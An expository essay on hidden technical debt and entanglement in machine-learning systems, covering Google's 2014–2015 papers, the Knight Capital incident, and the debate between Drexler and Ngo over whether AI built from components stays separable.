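# Hidden technical debt and entanglement in machine-learning systems

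## Machine-learning systems, technical debt and modules

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Web shops, banks and search engines depend on it. The engineers who maintain such software report that changing one part often alters how the other parts behave, which they call entanglement, and that this makes the software slow and expensive to improve. They call the expense technical debt, a term borrowed from finance. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google added the word "hidden" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), where they argued that much of the cost lies in the connections between parts and cannot be seen by reading the code.

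### Models, features and pipelines

An online shop has to choose which products to show each visitor. Nobody understands shoppers' tastes well enough to program the rules, but the shop has a log of earlier visits. For every product shown, the log contains a few facts about the product and the visitor, and whether the visitor clicked. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the facts features and the outcome (click or no click) the label. It defines a model as the mathematical construct that takes features as input and returns a prediction.

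A small click model might use two features. Let x₁ be 1 if the visitor has bought from the same category before, and let x₂ be 1 if the product is on sale; each is 0 otherwise. The model computes a weighted sum, z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and converts it to a predicted probability of a click, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With b = −3, w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 0.8, a visitor who has bought from the category before and is looking at a discounted product gets z = −1 and so p ≈ 0.27. A visitor who has not, looking at a full-price product, gets p ≈ 0.05.

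A training program, not a person, sets b and the weights w₁ and w₂. It runs through the log, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, adjusts the numbers slightly to shrink that gap, and repeats until the gap stops shrinking. Large models have billions of weights and a much more complicated formula, but training them still means adjusting numbers until the predictions fit the examples.

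A model that is trained only once goes stale as customers change. Google's *Production ML systems* course describes a model trained on flower purchases from July and August that works for several months, then makes terrible predictions around Valentine's Day. Teams may retrain models by hand or on a schedule, and Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide lists other triggers, including new data and a drop in the model's measured performance. After retraining, the same input can give a different output. If this month's log yields w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 1.5, the prediction for the returning customer and the discounted product rises from 0.27 to 0.38, although nobody has edited the code.

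A machine-learning pipeline is the series of programs that turns raw logs into a working model. As Google Cloud describes it, the pipeline extracts the data, cleans it and converts it into features, trains the model, tests it on held-out examples, checks that it beats a baseline such as the current model, deploys it and monitors it. A data scientist may do all of this by hand at first, but a team that retrains every week needs to automate it.

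The shop will also have more than one model. Some clicks come from automated programs used to push a product up the page, so a fraud filter scores every logged click. The pipeline removes the suspicious ones before it trains the click model. A ranking model then orders the products by weighing the click model's predictions against price, stock and delivery time. Each of these models is a component, meaning a part of the system with its own inputs and outputs. The fraud filter is upstream of the click model because its output feeds into the click model, and the ranking model is downstream because it uses the click model's predictions.

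Arrangements like this are common. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook on turning models into products, describes a property website where one model might estimate a home's state of repair from photographs and pass the estimate to other models as a feature. The site could have separate models for a home's value, its time to sale and its place in the search results, all using the same data. Most components are not models, though. The shop also needs a payment service, customer accounts, a stock database and the code that draws the page. Kästner's chapter *From Models to Systems* advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable function, which will sometimes return a wrong answer, and to build the other parts accordingly. For example, a toaster with a model that chooses the toasting time should also have a plain timer that cuts the heat after a set maximum.

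Many teams have recently stopped training their own models. Instead, they write instructions for a large general-purpose model that another company has trained and controls, and they combine several calls to it with search tools and ordinary code. The shop could replace its ranking model this way, but the replacement would still depend on the click model.

### Technical debt

The debt metaphor comes from outside machine learning. Ward Cunningham used it in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a program that his small team had written for managers of short-term securities. The team released early versions, learned what customers needed and repeatedly rewrote the mature parts. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds the work if the programmers soon pay it back with a rewrite. If they don't, every minute they spend on code that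 is not quite right counts as interest, which can eventually bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

Cunningham used "debt" in a fairly narrow sense, for the gap between a program and what its programmers had since come to understand about the problem. In the 2009 video *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalled needing to explain to his boss at a financial software company why the team kept reworking a program that already ran. He said he was never in favour of writing code badly, and that repaying the debt depends on the first version being clean enough to rework.

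The term has since widened to cover most kinds of shortcuts. A definition from a 2016 Dagstuhl seminar, quoted in Kästner's chapter *Technical Debt*, includes any design choice that is convenient in the short term but makes a later change more costly or impossible. Engineers discussing machine learning usually intend this wider sense, in which technical debt is the future maintenance cost that a team takes on by building quickly.

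Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) illustrates the metaphor with numbers. Suppose a new feature (here meaning something the program can do) would take four days to add to a tidy program but takes six because the program is a mess. The two extra days are the interest, and the five days it would take to tidy the program are the principal. Tidying first is slower for one new feature, at nine days against six, but slightly faster for three such features, at 17 days against 18. Fowler adds that nobody can measure these quantities very accurately, so the calculation can inform the decision but not settle it.

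Technical debt, like a business loan, can be worth taking on to get something sooner. If the shop's team finishes its click model in November, it could spend two months automating the pipeline, or it could copy the model onto the server by hand, catch the Christmas season and accept that every update until spring will be laborious and error-prone. Copying by hand may well be right if the team chooses it knowingly and records the work it has put off. Kästner gives the example of a company that deploys delivery robots in many cities while their navigation is still poor, and pays people to steer them remotely, because early customers and investors are worth more to it than the wages. He calls such debt prudent, whereas skipping safety tests on the robot's vision would be reckless. Fowler is more sceptical about borrowing for speed. He thinks untidy code slows a team within weeks, so teams that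 cut corners to meet a deadline often deliver later than they otherwise would have.

Fowler points out that the metaphor also fails in one respect. Bank interest builds up with time, but bad code makes extra work only when a programmer works on it, so an ugly part of a program that nobody needs to change makes none. Retrained models don't fit this rule well. The code of the shop's click model may stay the same for a year while its predictions shift every week, and any system that uses them has to cope with the changes.

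### Modules, interfaces and specifications

Entanglement looks like a defect because engineers expect to be able to change one part of a well-made system and leave the rest alone. This expectation comes from other trades as much as from software. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) recall in *Specifications* that the door of one Ford Model K would not fit another until somebody adjusted it. Later cars were built from standard parts that different firms could make and a mechanic could swap. A module is a part of a program that programmers can write, test and replace in this way.

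Two kinds of description make it possible to swap one module for another. An interface describes the form of a module's inputs and outputs, much as hinge positions and frame size determine which doors will fit. A specification also states which outputs are correct for which inputs. For some tasks, the task statement is itself a specification. Stoica and colleagues give the example of solving x³ − x = 0, where anyone can test a proposed answer by substituting it into the equation (0, 1 and −1 pass). No such test exists for a request such as "write a polite email".

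*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (David Parnas, 1972) examines where one module should stop and the next begin, using a small program that makes an index. The program takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The line "hidden technical debt" also appears as "technical debt hidden" and "debt hidden technical", so a reader can find it under any of its words.

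The conventional design follows the order of the work. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the rotations, a third sorts them, a fourth prints them, and a fifth runs the other four in turn. All of them rely on how the text is stored in memory, with four characters packed into each storage unit. If a programmer later stores the characters unpacked, every module has to change.

In Parnas's alternative, a single module stores the lines, and only the code inside it deals with the packing. The other modules call a function, CHAR(r, w, c), which returns character number c of word w in line r. A programmer can change the packing, or move some of the text out of main memory, by rewriting that one module. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides one design decision from the rest of the system, ideally one that is likely to change. He expected good modules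 to let separate groups work with little need to talk to each other, to allow a drastic change to one module without changing the others, and to let a person study the system one module at a time.

Parnas noticed that the two designs might produce the same program once assembled. They differ in how they divide the work among people and in how much each person has to know about the others' decisions. He also found a mistake in his own design. The rotation module's interface fixed the order of the rotations, although no other module needed this, and so ruled out a version that produced them already sorted. A good interface specifies only what its users need.

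Interfaces alone do not guarantee right answers, and for that engineers need specifications. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, illustrate this with the most boring program they could think of, a tax calculator. It has three components. One computes a person's adjusted income, one computes the deductions, which depend partly on that income, and one writes out the return. For a taxpayer with data d, the whole calculation is

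return(d) = report(income(d), deductions(d, income(d))).

Tax law determines the correct output of each component for every input. If the income component gives the lawful income, the deductions component receives the right figure. If the deductions component then gives the lawful deductions for that figure, the report component receives two right figures, and a correct report component will produce a correct return. Nobody has to check the combination separately, because it is correct whenever the parts are.

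The same logic applies to finding a fault. In an invented example, a taxpayer earns 51,000 and pays 3,000 into a pension that the law exempts, so the adjusted income is 48,000. The law allows a deduction of 10,000 for adjusted incomes below 50,000 and 6,000 for all others, so the taxable income should be 38,000. But the income component has a bug that omits the pension, so it outputs 51,000. The deductions component then outputs 6,000, and the return shows a taxable income of 45,000. Both intermediate figures are wrong, but 6,000 is the correct deduction for an income of 51,000, so the fault lies entirely in the income component. A programmer can repair that component and leave the other two alone.

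Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that two bugs can cancel each other out on some returns, so repairing only one can make a correct return wrong. The specification shows where the other bug is, so the programmer can repair that too. Once every component meets its specification, no errors remain.

Real software seldom meets this standard. Most specifications are loose descriptions in ordinary language, and many programs have no written specification. Kästner and colleagues think this matters less than it seems, because when two programmers disagree about whose module is at fault, they can usually work out on the spot what each module should have done. They are less optimistic about modules whose authors never considered each other's work. In one of their examples, a blog add-on replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiling face. Each works by itself,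 but if the second runs first, it replaces the end of the weather marker, and the reader sees "[:weather" followed by a smiling face instead of a forecast. Both authors had assumed that their add-on would receive the post as the blogger wrote it.

A shop uses a click model because nobody can write down the rule that determines whether people click. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers need machine learning in exactly such cases. The model has a tidy interface that takes in facts and returns a number between 0 and 1. But because nobody can write down the rule, there is no specification for judging whether 0.27 is the right answer for a particular visitor. Without one, it is not obvious that the reasoning about the tax return applies to the model.

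## The claim that AI systems built from components stay separable

Some writers on AI are confident that systems built from components stay separable. Eric Drexler makes the fullest case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposes a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text, as an alternative to the common picture of future AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. Together, the services would give people the same abilities, and some would build new services. Drexler presents this partly as a description of how companies already make AI products and partly as advice on how they should continue.

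### Services with boundaries

Drexler defines a service as a behaviour that users can call on, whatever machinery produces it. He recommends that engineers start from a behaviour they want and ask how to implement it, rather than start from a complicated system and ask how it will behave. This is close to Parnas's information hiding, and Drexler also draws on separation of concerns (each part deals with one matter), encapsulation (a part keeps its workings out of reach of the others) and modularity. He credits these ideas with making programs easier to design, analyse, combine and reuse, and he predicts that they "can and will scale" to systems far more capable than people. He advises engineers to build AI from distinct parts, because modular architectures make systems easier to understand and predict.

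Drexler argues in a footnote that a system can be transparent even if its components are opaque. He accepts that deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of weights, produces opaque models and may always do so. But engineers can know a good deal about what a model can do without knowing how it works, because they control what goes into it and what comes out.

Drexler argues that a model cannot pass on information it never received. If an online shop gives its fraud filter nothing that bears on customers' addresses, no downstream model can learn an address from the filter, however the filter encodes its output. Skills are limited in a similar way. A vision system will not be able to prove theorems, and a model that has a good external tool during training will tend to use the tool instead of developing the same ability internally. Engineers can then monitor its calls to the tool.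 For example, a system that organises food production should set off a warning if it starts calling services for making neurotoxins. To check whether an opaque signal between two models contains a particular kind of information, engineers can train another model to extract it.

The point about information holds for any model. The point about skills is weaker now that companies build many components from general-purpose models, which have many skills unrelated to the component's task. But both points concern limits on the information a component has and what it can do, and entanglement can arise well within those limits. The shop may know exactly which facts its fraud filter receives and still not know how the click model's predictions will change when the filter becomes stricter.

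To show that real systems have many parts, Drexler quotes Google's 2015 paper on hidden technical debt, in which Sculley and colleagues observe that machine-learning code is a small fraction of a working system and that the infrastructure around it is vast. The quotation is accurate, but it omits the paper's warning that models erode the boundaries between the parts. In the same passage, Drexler singles out a different boundary, between the systems that develop AI and the products they produce. A company could respect that boundary by releasing only finished and tested models, and still find that the released models depended on one another.

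Drexler concedes that some arrangements of stable components could show unexpected kinds of harmful behaviour, but he expects developers to notice and avoid such arrangements. He also thinks that a system with parts is easier to understand and control than a single opaque system with the same abilities, which could be true even if the parts were badly entangled.

### Compound AI systems

Five years later, *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) made a related case with existing products in mind. It defines a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that search a collection of documents) and other tools. Many of these systems centre on a large language model, which has learned to predict text and can follow written instructions. The group's colleagues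 at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on such models used a retriever and 30% used a chain of several steps.

The group prefers systems partly because they give developers more control. Training influences a model, but developers can almost never guarantee that it will avoid a given behaviour. They can, however, add a filter to catch bad outputs, or a retriever so that answers come with citations. Access rights are an even clearer case. A model trained on all of a company's files may reveal any of them to anyone, whereas developers can limit a retriever to the files that the person asking has permission to open. That limit is written in ordinary code and works whatever the model does, much as Drexler's argument about information would suggest.

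Zaharia and colleagues concede that getting the best quality from a compound system often requires developers to tune its components to one another. In their example, a language model turns a user's question into a search query, a retriever finds documents, and the model uses them to write an answer. Ideally, the model would learn to write queries that suit that particular retriever, and the retriever would learn to favour documents that suit that particular model. A team that did this and later bought a better retriever would have a model tuned to the old one. The group describes DSPy, a tool that automates this sort of tuning by adjusting the instructions and examples at every step to raise the score of the whole pipeline, and compares the effect to training a neural network end to end. Few engineers would expect to be able to replace one layer of a trained network with a layer from another.

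They also expect compound systems to be harder to debug than single models, because a program that takes a varying number of steps produces a more complicated trace. As an example of a security problem, they give a chatbot with a content filter, which can create risks that the separate models do not have. They also use the filter as an example of better control.

Companies tend to state the benefit without the concession. In IBM's guide *What are compound AI systems?*, Stryker writes that each component "can be independently updated or replaced" when better technology arrives, without rebuilding the rest. He adds that compound systems are resilient when individual components fail, though he admits that they are trickier to operate. "Replaced" could mean that the new component runs, or that the system also works as well as it did before. A new retriever will run if it accepts the same queries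 and returns documents in the same format, but the point about tuning gives some reason to doubt that the system will answer questions as well.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a component. In *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) count parts that learn together in a single training run as one model, however specialised each becomes. This undercuts one of Drexler's examples. He cites a 2017 translation system in which a router sends fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts, which came to specialise without anybody assigning them subjects. He takes this as a sign that even seemingly indivisible tasks lead to a division of labour. The example does support that view, but the router and the experts learned together, so it gives no reason to think that anyone could replace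 one expert without changing the rest.

The same paper describes developers moving in the other direction, from several components to one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had one network for proposing moves and another for judging positions, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined the two in a single network. A self-driving car could also have a separate network for each type of sensor, or one network that takes in all the signals. Schiestle and Imbrie expect the single network to be more efficient and the separate ones to be easier to extend. Separate components are thus a design choice, and a developer may give them up to gain a little more performance.

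### Ngo's objection and Drexler's later view

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, an early reply to Drexler, Ngo (2019) argued that many complex tasks do not break down easily into separable subtasks. His example was writing the post itself. For most of that time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how several services would divide up the understanding of a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay.

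Ngo objected to requiring that people specify, or even be able to understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate, though he did not argue against advanced AI being modular. He expected systems built under that requirement to be outcompeted by systems that learned their own organisation, since people do not know which organisation is best. As evidence, he pointed out that end-to-end training already outperformed other approaches on fairly simple tasks. He also noted that if any learned part could count as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and calling something a service would be no assurance that it was safe.

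Drexler and Ngo could both accept that modules will exist. They disagree about whether it is practical for engineers to insist on modules with boundaries that people understand. Events since 2019 partly support both views. Language models developed their abilities inside single networks whose organisation nobody specified, and a commenter on the online post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objected that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was more unified than Drexler's writing had led readers to expect. But many products built on those models do have parts with boundaries that people chose, and the messages between those parts are often in plain English.

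In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models in 2019, but maintains that AI is dividing into specialised models directed by general ones. One of his arguments is about the computation needed to train a model, which grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. Because the best amount of text also grows with the number of weights, the computation rises roughly with the square of the model's size. Training one model with 500 billion weights therefore takes about as much computation as training 100 models with 50 billion each.

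The restatement is more explicit about maintenance than the 2019 report. Drexler writes that developers can update specialised models independently, without retraining the whole system, and that defined interfaces let them isolate, monitor and constrain important abilities. He expects the components to remain comprehensible even when their combined behaviour is not, and warns that combining components in new ways can create new risks. He cites no experiments in which someone updated one model and measured the effect on the others, so his claim about independent updates is a prediction based on the architecture.

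Two of his other expectations are hard to reconcile with it. He predicts that models will stop exchanging text and start passing each other vectors, long lists of numbers taken from inside the network. Developers would have to train the connection between each pair of models, and people could not read the vectors. Ngo said this kind of interface would win. Training another model to extract information from such signals, as Drexler suggested in 2019, might help, but it would reveal only the kinds of information that somebody thought to look for.

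The other difficulty comes from Drexler's essay on open agencies, his term for arrangements in which some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them and others carry out the approved steps. He stresses that the architecture describes roles, and that one large model could fill all of them. People could still inspect the plans passed between roles, but an update to that model would change the planner, the critic and the worker at once, so separate roles would not provide the separate updates he describes elsewhere.

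In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler makes the more modest argument that a system's trustworthiness comes from its structure of competing proposals, critics and monitors, and does not require every component to be reliable. A system might be trustworthy in that sense even if its components were hard to repair one at a time.

### Three properties to test

The claim that engineers can take apart AI systems built from components and correct them one component at a time combines several claims, each of which could be true or false independently. Three of them can be tested.

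A component is separable if engineers can replace it and leave the others as they are. They can test this by swapping the component and measuring how well the whole system does its job, not just whether it runs, then retraining or adjusting the other components to suit the replacement and measuring again. If the adjustment improves performance little across many such swaps, the component is separable. A large improvement is evidence against separability because it shows that the other components had been fitted to the old one.

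A system is analysable if engineers can trace its failures to particular components. They could record what passes between the components and then, for a failed case, replace each component's output in turn with a correct one to see when the failure disappears. That works for the tax return, where the law supplies the correct figure. Nobody knows the correct figure for the shop's click model, so the evidence has to be less direct. The claim would gain support if separate investigators usually blamed the same component and repairing it usually fixed the failure. Failures in which every component passed its own checks would count against the claim, as would failures that a change to either of two components could have fixed, because the blame would then depend on which one the investigator tried first.

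A component is independently correctable if a fix that improves it on its own test does not make the whole system worse. A component can be separable without being independently correctable. Suppose the shop gets 50 orders per thousand visits and installs a fraud filter that catches more fraud. If orders fall to 46, then rise to 52 once the team retrains the other models, the filter was not separable, but the shop ends up better off. If retraining brings orders only from 46 to 47, the filter is fairly separable, because retraining the other models made little difference, but the shop is still worse off than before the filter was improved.

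One such case would prove that better components do not guarantee a better system. The same thing can happen in ordinary software when engineers fix one of two bugs that cancel out. Neither Drexler nor Zaharia and colleagues offer a guarantee, and the harm would count seriously against their claims only if it were common, hard to catch before release, or worse than what happens when engineers try to correct a single large model.

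## What Google's engineers reported in 2014 and 2015

Years before Drexler predicted that developers could update one model and leave the rest alone, engineers at Google had described what such updates were like in practice. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2014) wrote *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, a short paper for a workshop on software engineering. The eight authors and two others expanded it into *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which they presented in 2015 at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Lukas Biewald, who hosts the podcast Gradient Dissent, credits the first paper with inspiring many people, himself included, to start companies that make machine-learning tools.

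### The authors and their evidence

All ten authors worked at Google. Seven of them had also helped to write an earlier paper on the company's advertising system, which gives an idea of the work they did. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system estimates the likelihood that a person will click on an advertisement shown with search results. The estimate and the advertisers' bids go into an auction, which determines the advertisements on the page, their order and their prices. The formula is the same as in the shop's click model, but with billions of weights instead of two. Hundreds of active models drew on thousands of input signals, and a team might use signals that it had not developed.

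The 2015 paper is testimony from people with that kind of experience, who thank colleagues in the acknowledgments for "accumulated folk wisdom". It contains no count of systems, no sample and no cost in hours or money. Most of its examples begin with "consider" or "suppose", and the engineers do not say which come from real cases.

One of the conference's reviewers asked for more empirical evidence, and another wanted case studies of real systems. Two others supported the paper based on their own work, one of whom had spent two years in industry after a long university career. Sculley and colleagues replied that evidence and case studies would help, but that they had put breadth first within an eight-page limit and had plenty of material. The published paper still has no case study from Google.

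The only figures from inside Google are in the 2014 version, which a blog summary with the same title, *Machine Learning* (2016), quotes at length. One team that used a feature-tracking tool could safely delete thousands of lines of feature-related code every quarter. A clean-up of one important system removed tens of thousands of lines of unused experimental code. Neither figure comes with the size of the system or the time the engineers saved.

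### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues introduce entanglement as a problem within a single model. Suppose a model uses features x₁ to xₙ. If the distribution of x₁'s values changes, the importance, weights or use of the other n − 1 features may change. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. The engineers call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

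The shop's click model, for example, gives the feature "on sale" a weight of 0.8. Suppose the team adds a feature for whether the visitor arrived from the sale newsletter. Newsletter readers mostly look at discounted products, so the two features carry much of the same information. Training will probably split the weight between them, which lowers the weight on "on sale" even though nobody changed that feature.

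CACE also covers the settings that engineers choose before or during training. The 2015 paper lists hyper-parameters (numbers that control, for example, how fast the weights adjust), sampling methods, the threshold for stopping training, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak". McMahan and colleagues had already seen this in the advertising system, where the best value for one number that controlled learning speed varied a fair bit with the features and the data. They also tried rescaling every training example to a similar magnitude. Early results showed small gains in accuracy, but the team could not turn them into an overall improvement and suspected that the rescaling interacted with other settings.

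The slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" is stronger than the statement behind it. Sculley and colleagues write only that the other weights *may* change, without saying by how much. If the weight on "on sale" moved from 0.80 to 0.79, the slogan would hold, but the shop would lose nothing. In 2014 they wrote that models make it "effectively impossible" to isolate improvements. In 2015 they dropped "effectively" without giving new evidence.

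Even so, this kind of dependence does come from learning. Training produced the dependence between the shop's two features from the log, and will produce a different one from next month's log. In a program like Parnas's index, programmers write the dependencies themselves and can rewrite them.

CACE covers separate components less fully, since the features and settings of one model are not components in Drexler's sense. It applies to separate components through the selection of data. A stricter fraud filter at the shop would change the data that the click model learns from and, through it, potentially every weight. Sculley and colleagues also describe more direct links between models, as when engineers average their outputs, one model corrects another, or models affect each other through users' behaviour.

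### Signals that change underneath a model

Many features come from sources such as another team's model or a lookup table that somebody updates every week. The 2015 paper calls this reliance a data dependency. Compilers and linkers, the tools that assemble ordinary programs, can list the code a program depends on, and the build usually fails if a piece is missing. Few tools did the same for data at the time, so engineers could build up long chains of dependencies that nobody had mapped.

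Their most telling example is a signal that has long been wrong. A model trained on it will have adapted to the error, so correcting the signal without notice will suddenly affect that model. Suppose a fault in the shop's click model halves every prediction, and the ranking model learns to count each predicted click double. When the click model's owners repair the fault, the ranking model still doubles the predictions, which are now correct, so it ranks popular products above others with better prices or faster delivery.

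Doubling was correct for the predictions the ranking model received, so this case has no second error to find, unlike a pair of cancelling bugs in the tax calculator. The example counts against separability because engineers cannot replace the signal and leave the ranking model unchanged. It does not show that the repair would do lasting harm, since retraining would bring the multiplier back down.

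McMahan and colleagues describe a boundary that seems to have worked better. They kept the advertising system's predictions calibrated, so that about one in ten advertisements with a predicted click probability of 0.1 would get a click. They wrote that good calibration allows a "loosely coupled" design, in which engineers can improve the auction separately from the model. This is hard to reconcile with the "everything" in CACE, and many of the same people made both claims. But calibration only keeps the averages right, and a new model can have the same averages and still rank quite different advertisements highly. Sculley and colleagues also list layers of calibration code among the things that can lock in old assumptions.

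Sculley and colleagues also discuss decision thresholds, such as the cut-off above which a program marks an email as spam or shows an advertisement. Engineers often set a threshold by hand, and it may be wrong after the model is retrained on new data. The shop's click model gave a returning customer looking at a discounted product a probability of 0.27 before retraining and 0.38 after it. If the shop sends a reminder email whenever the probability is above 0.3, that customer now gets one, although nobody has changed the rule or the code. Updating the thresholds of many models by hand is slow and easy to get wrong, so the engineers suggest having a program choose each one by testing candidate values on held-out data.

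Removing a feature that a model barely needs can still do damage. In the paper's example, a company moves from an old product numbering scheme to a new one and, to ease the transition, leaves both in its model as features. New products have only a new number, but older ones may have both, and the model goes on using the old numbers for some of them. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The 2014 version adds that the usual tests would not catch this, because no other program uses the old numbers any more. The deletion does damage because the live model still uses them. The engineers could have removed the feature safely by retraining the model without it.

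Such features accumulate in several ways. A useful feature may become redundant. A team in a hurry may test a bundle of features together and keep them all, including those that add nothing. A researcher may add a feature for a tiny gain in accuracy. Two features may usually occur together when only one causes the outcome, and the model gives weight to both, or to the wrong one, so its predictions can get worse if the two stop occurring together. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly retraining the model with each feature left out in turn to see which ones it can do without, though this takes a lot of retraining in a system with thousands of features.

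### Undeclared consumers

The owners of a model may also not know who uses its predictions. Other teams can often read them from a shared file or log, and an engineer with a deadline will use the most convenient signal available. Sculley and colleagues call a system that does this without the owners' knowledge an undeclared consumer. *Machine Learning* gives the example of a news site that predicts how often readers will click on each headline. A separate component that sets the type size later starts using these predictions too. Any change to the model, even an improvement, then changes how the page looks. Since readers click more on large headlines, the two components may also keep raising each other's output until every headline is very large.

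Ordinary software has the same trouble, and Google had measured it. The 2015 paper traces the idea to *Searching for Build Debt* (2012), by Morgenthaler, Gridnev and colleagues, who worked on the system that assembles Google's programs from their source code. The system had originally let any project use any other project's internal code, and a project learned that it had broken somebody's work only when someone complained. In June 2011 the team made new code private by default, which some engineers called "un-Googley". In February 2012, 40% of the 2,000 newest build files were public because their owners had explicitly chosen that setting.

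In a machine-learning system, a change to one component can break another without causing an error. When a project removes an ordinary function that another project calls, the second project stops building, and somebody complains. But if the news site retrains its model, the component that chooses the type size will accept the new prediction because it is still a number between 0 and 1.

### The code around the model

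Several of the engineers' other complaints concern ordinary code. Researchers tend to release learning methods as general-purpose packages, and a team that adopts one has to write code to get its data in and the predictions out, which Sculley and colleagues call glue code. They estimate that a mature system "might end up being (at most) 5% machine learning code", with glue making up the rest. People often repeat the figure as a measurement, but the engineers offered it as a possibility and did not mention a count. The argument does not depend on the exact number. The more glue a team writes around one package, the more closely its system fits that package's quirks, and the harder it is to try another. The engineers advise wrapping the package in a common interface or, if it is small enough, rewriting the learning method.

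Glue code that prepares data can grow into what Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle. Each time someone finds a new data source, they add a step to fetch it, join it to the rest and perhaps save an intermediate file. Each step is reasonable, but eventually nobody can tell which files matter, and the only convincing test is to run the whole pipeline. Sculley and colleagues think the solution is to plan data collection as a whole, even if this means rebuilding the pipeline from scratch. They partly blame companies that keep researchers and engineers in separate teams, so that the engineers receive the models as black boxes.

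Ordinary software also has configuration, the settings that determine what a system does. In a mature system that engineers are still developing, configuration can run to far more lines than the code. The paper gives examples of what it has to cover when a system learns from data. One feature was logged incorrectly from 14 to 17 September. Another does not exist in data from before 7 October. The code for a third has to treat data from before 1 November differently, because the log format changed then. A fourth is not available in live use, so the team has to substitute something similar. An ordinary program's configuration mostly has to describe the current format of its inputs, but the configuration for a model trained on last year's log also has to record everything that went wrong with that log. If that record contains a mistake, training will usually still finish and produce a model.

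### Dead code and Knight Capital

Engineers often test a new idea by adding a branch to the live program that a setting switches on. Each branch takes little work to add, but ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, too many to test. The branches tend to stay after the experiments end. Google's ordinary programs had many such leftovers. Morgenthaler and colleagues counted more than half a million command-line flags, which are settings that a user can give a program when starting it, and found about 150,000 that seemed always to have had the same value. In a clean-up drive, engineers examined about 6,000 flags, judged that about 60% were still in use, and removed 2,300 along with 272,000 lines of code.

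The only disaster named in the 2015 paper concerns code of this kind. Sculley and colleagues write that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of "obsolete experimental codepaths". They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, but the SEC's announcement (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains how the loss happened.

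Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The new code should have replaced the old on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one.

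On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 45 minutes. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

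The SEC order supports the warning about dead code, although Power Peg was a retired function rather than an experimental one. The router it describes followed written rules, with no sign of a trained model, so Knight's loss is evidence about software in general. It also shows that ordinary components cannot always be corrected independently, because the attempted fix removed the only code that was working. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation could have prevented the episode. That remedy is much easier than any the 2015 paper can offer for entangled weights.

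### Five questions without answers

Sculley and colleagues concede that technical debt has no strict measure, and that a team's speed does not show that its debt is low, because the full cost appears only later. In place of a measure they suggest five questions for a team to consider:

- How easily can the team test an entirely new algorithm at full scale?
- What are all the system's data dependencies, including the sources of its sources?
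- How precisely can the team measure the effect of a change?
- When one model or signal gets better, do others get worse?
- How long does a newcomer to the team need before doing useful work?

The question about improvement is very close to asking whether components can be corrected independently, and the one about measurement bears on whether a team can analyse its failures. The engineers were well placed to answer both. McMahan and colleagues had routinely compared versions of the advertising model, and they considered a 1% reduction in their measure of error large. Neither paper includes a table of the last hundred changes to signals, with the effect of each on the models that used the signal, which would have been valuable evidence. In 2023, another group at Google was still describing its efforts to define and measure debt in a magazine column, *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical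 Debt*.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

The papers are good evidence that these problems exist, because the engineers had worked on some of the largest learning systems of the time and were describing habits that reflect poorly on their own profession. People elsewhere recognised the problems too, including the two reviewers and an engineer who had worked at start-ups and at Google. The engineer wrote in *Nitpicking Machine Learning Technical Debt* (2020) that the same mistakes were "being made everywhere", but also called the 2015 paper an opinion piece. This is weaker support than independent reports would be, because all three had read the paper's list before comparing it with their own experience.

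Judging by the same reply, some of the difficulties seem to have come from a lack of tools. By 2020 engineers could buy or download programs that keep old versions of data and track which models use it, and the writer thought the 2015 paper's optimism about such tracking had been justified. The writer knew of no settled remedy for entanglement inside neural networks.

It is harder to say how far these reports apply outside Google. A change can cause trouble in many more places in a system with hundreds of models and thousands of signals than in one with three models. Google engineers give a similar warning in a book about how they maintain software: "Google's experience will probably not match yours."

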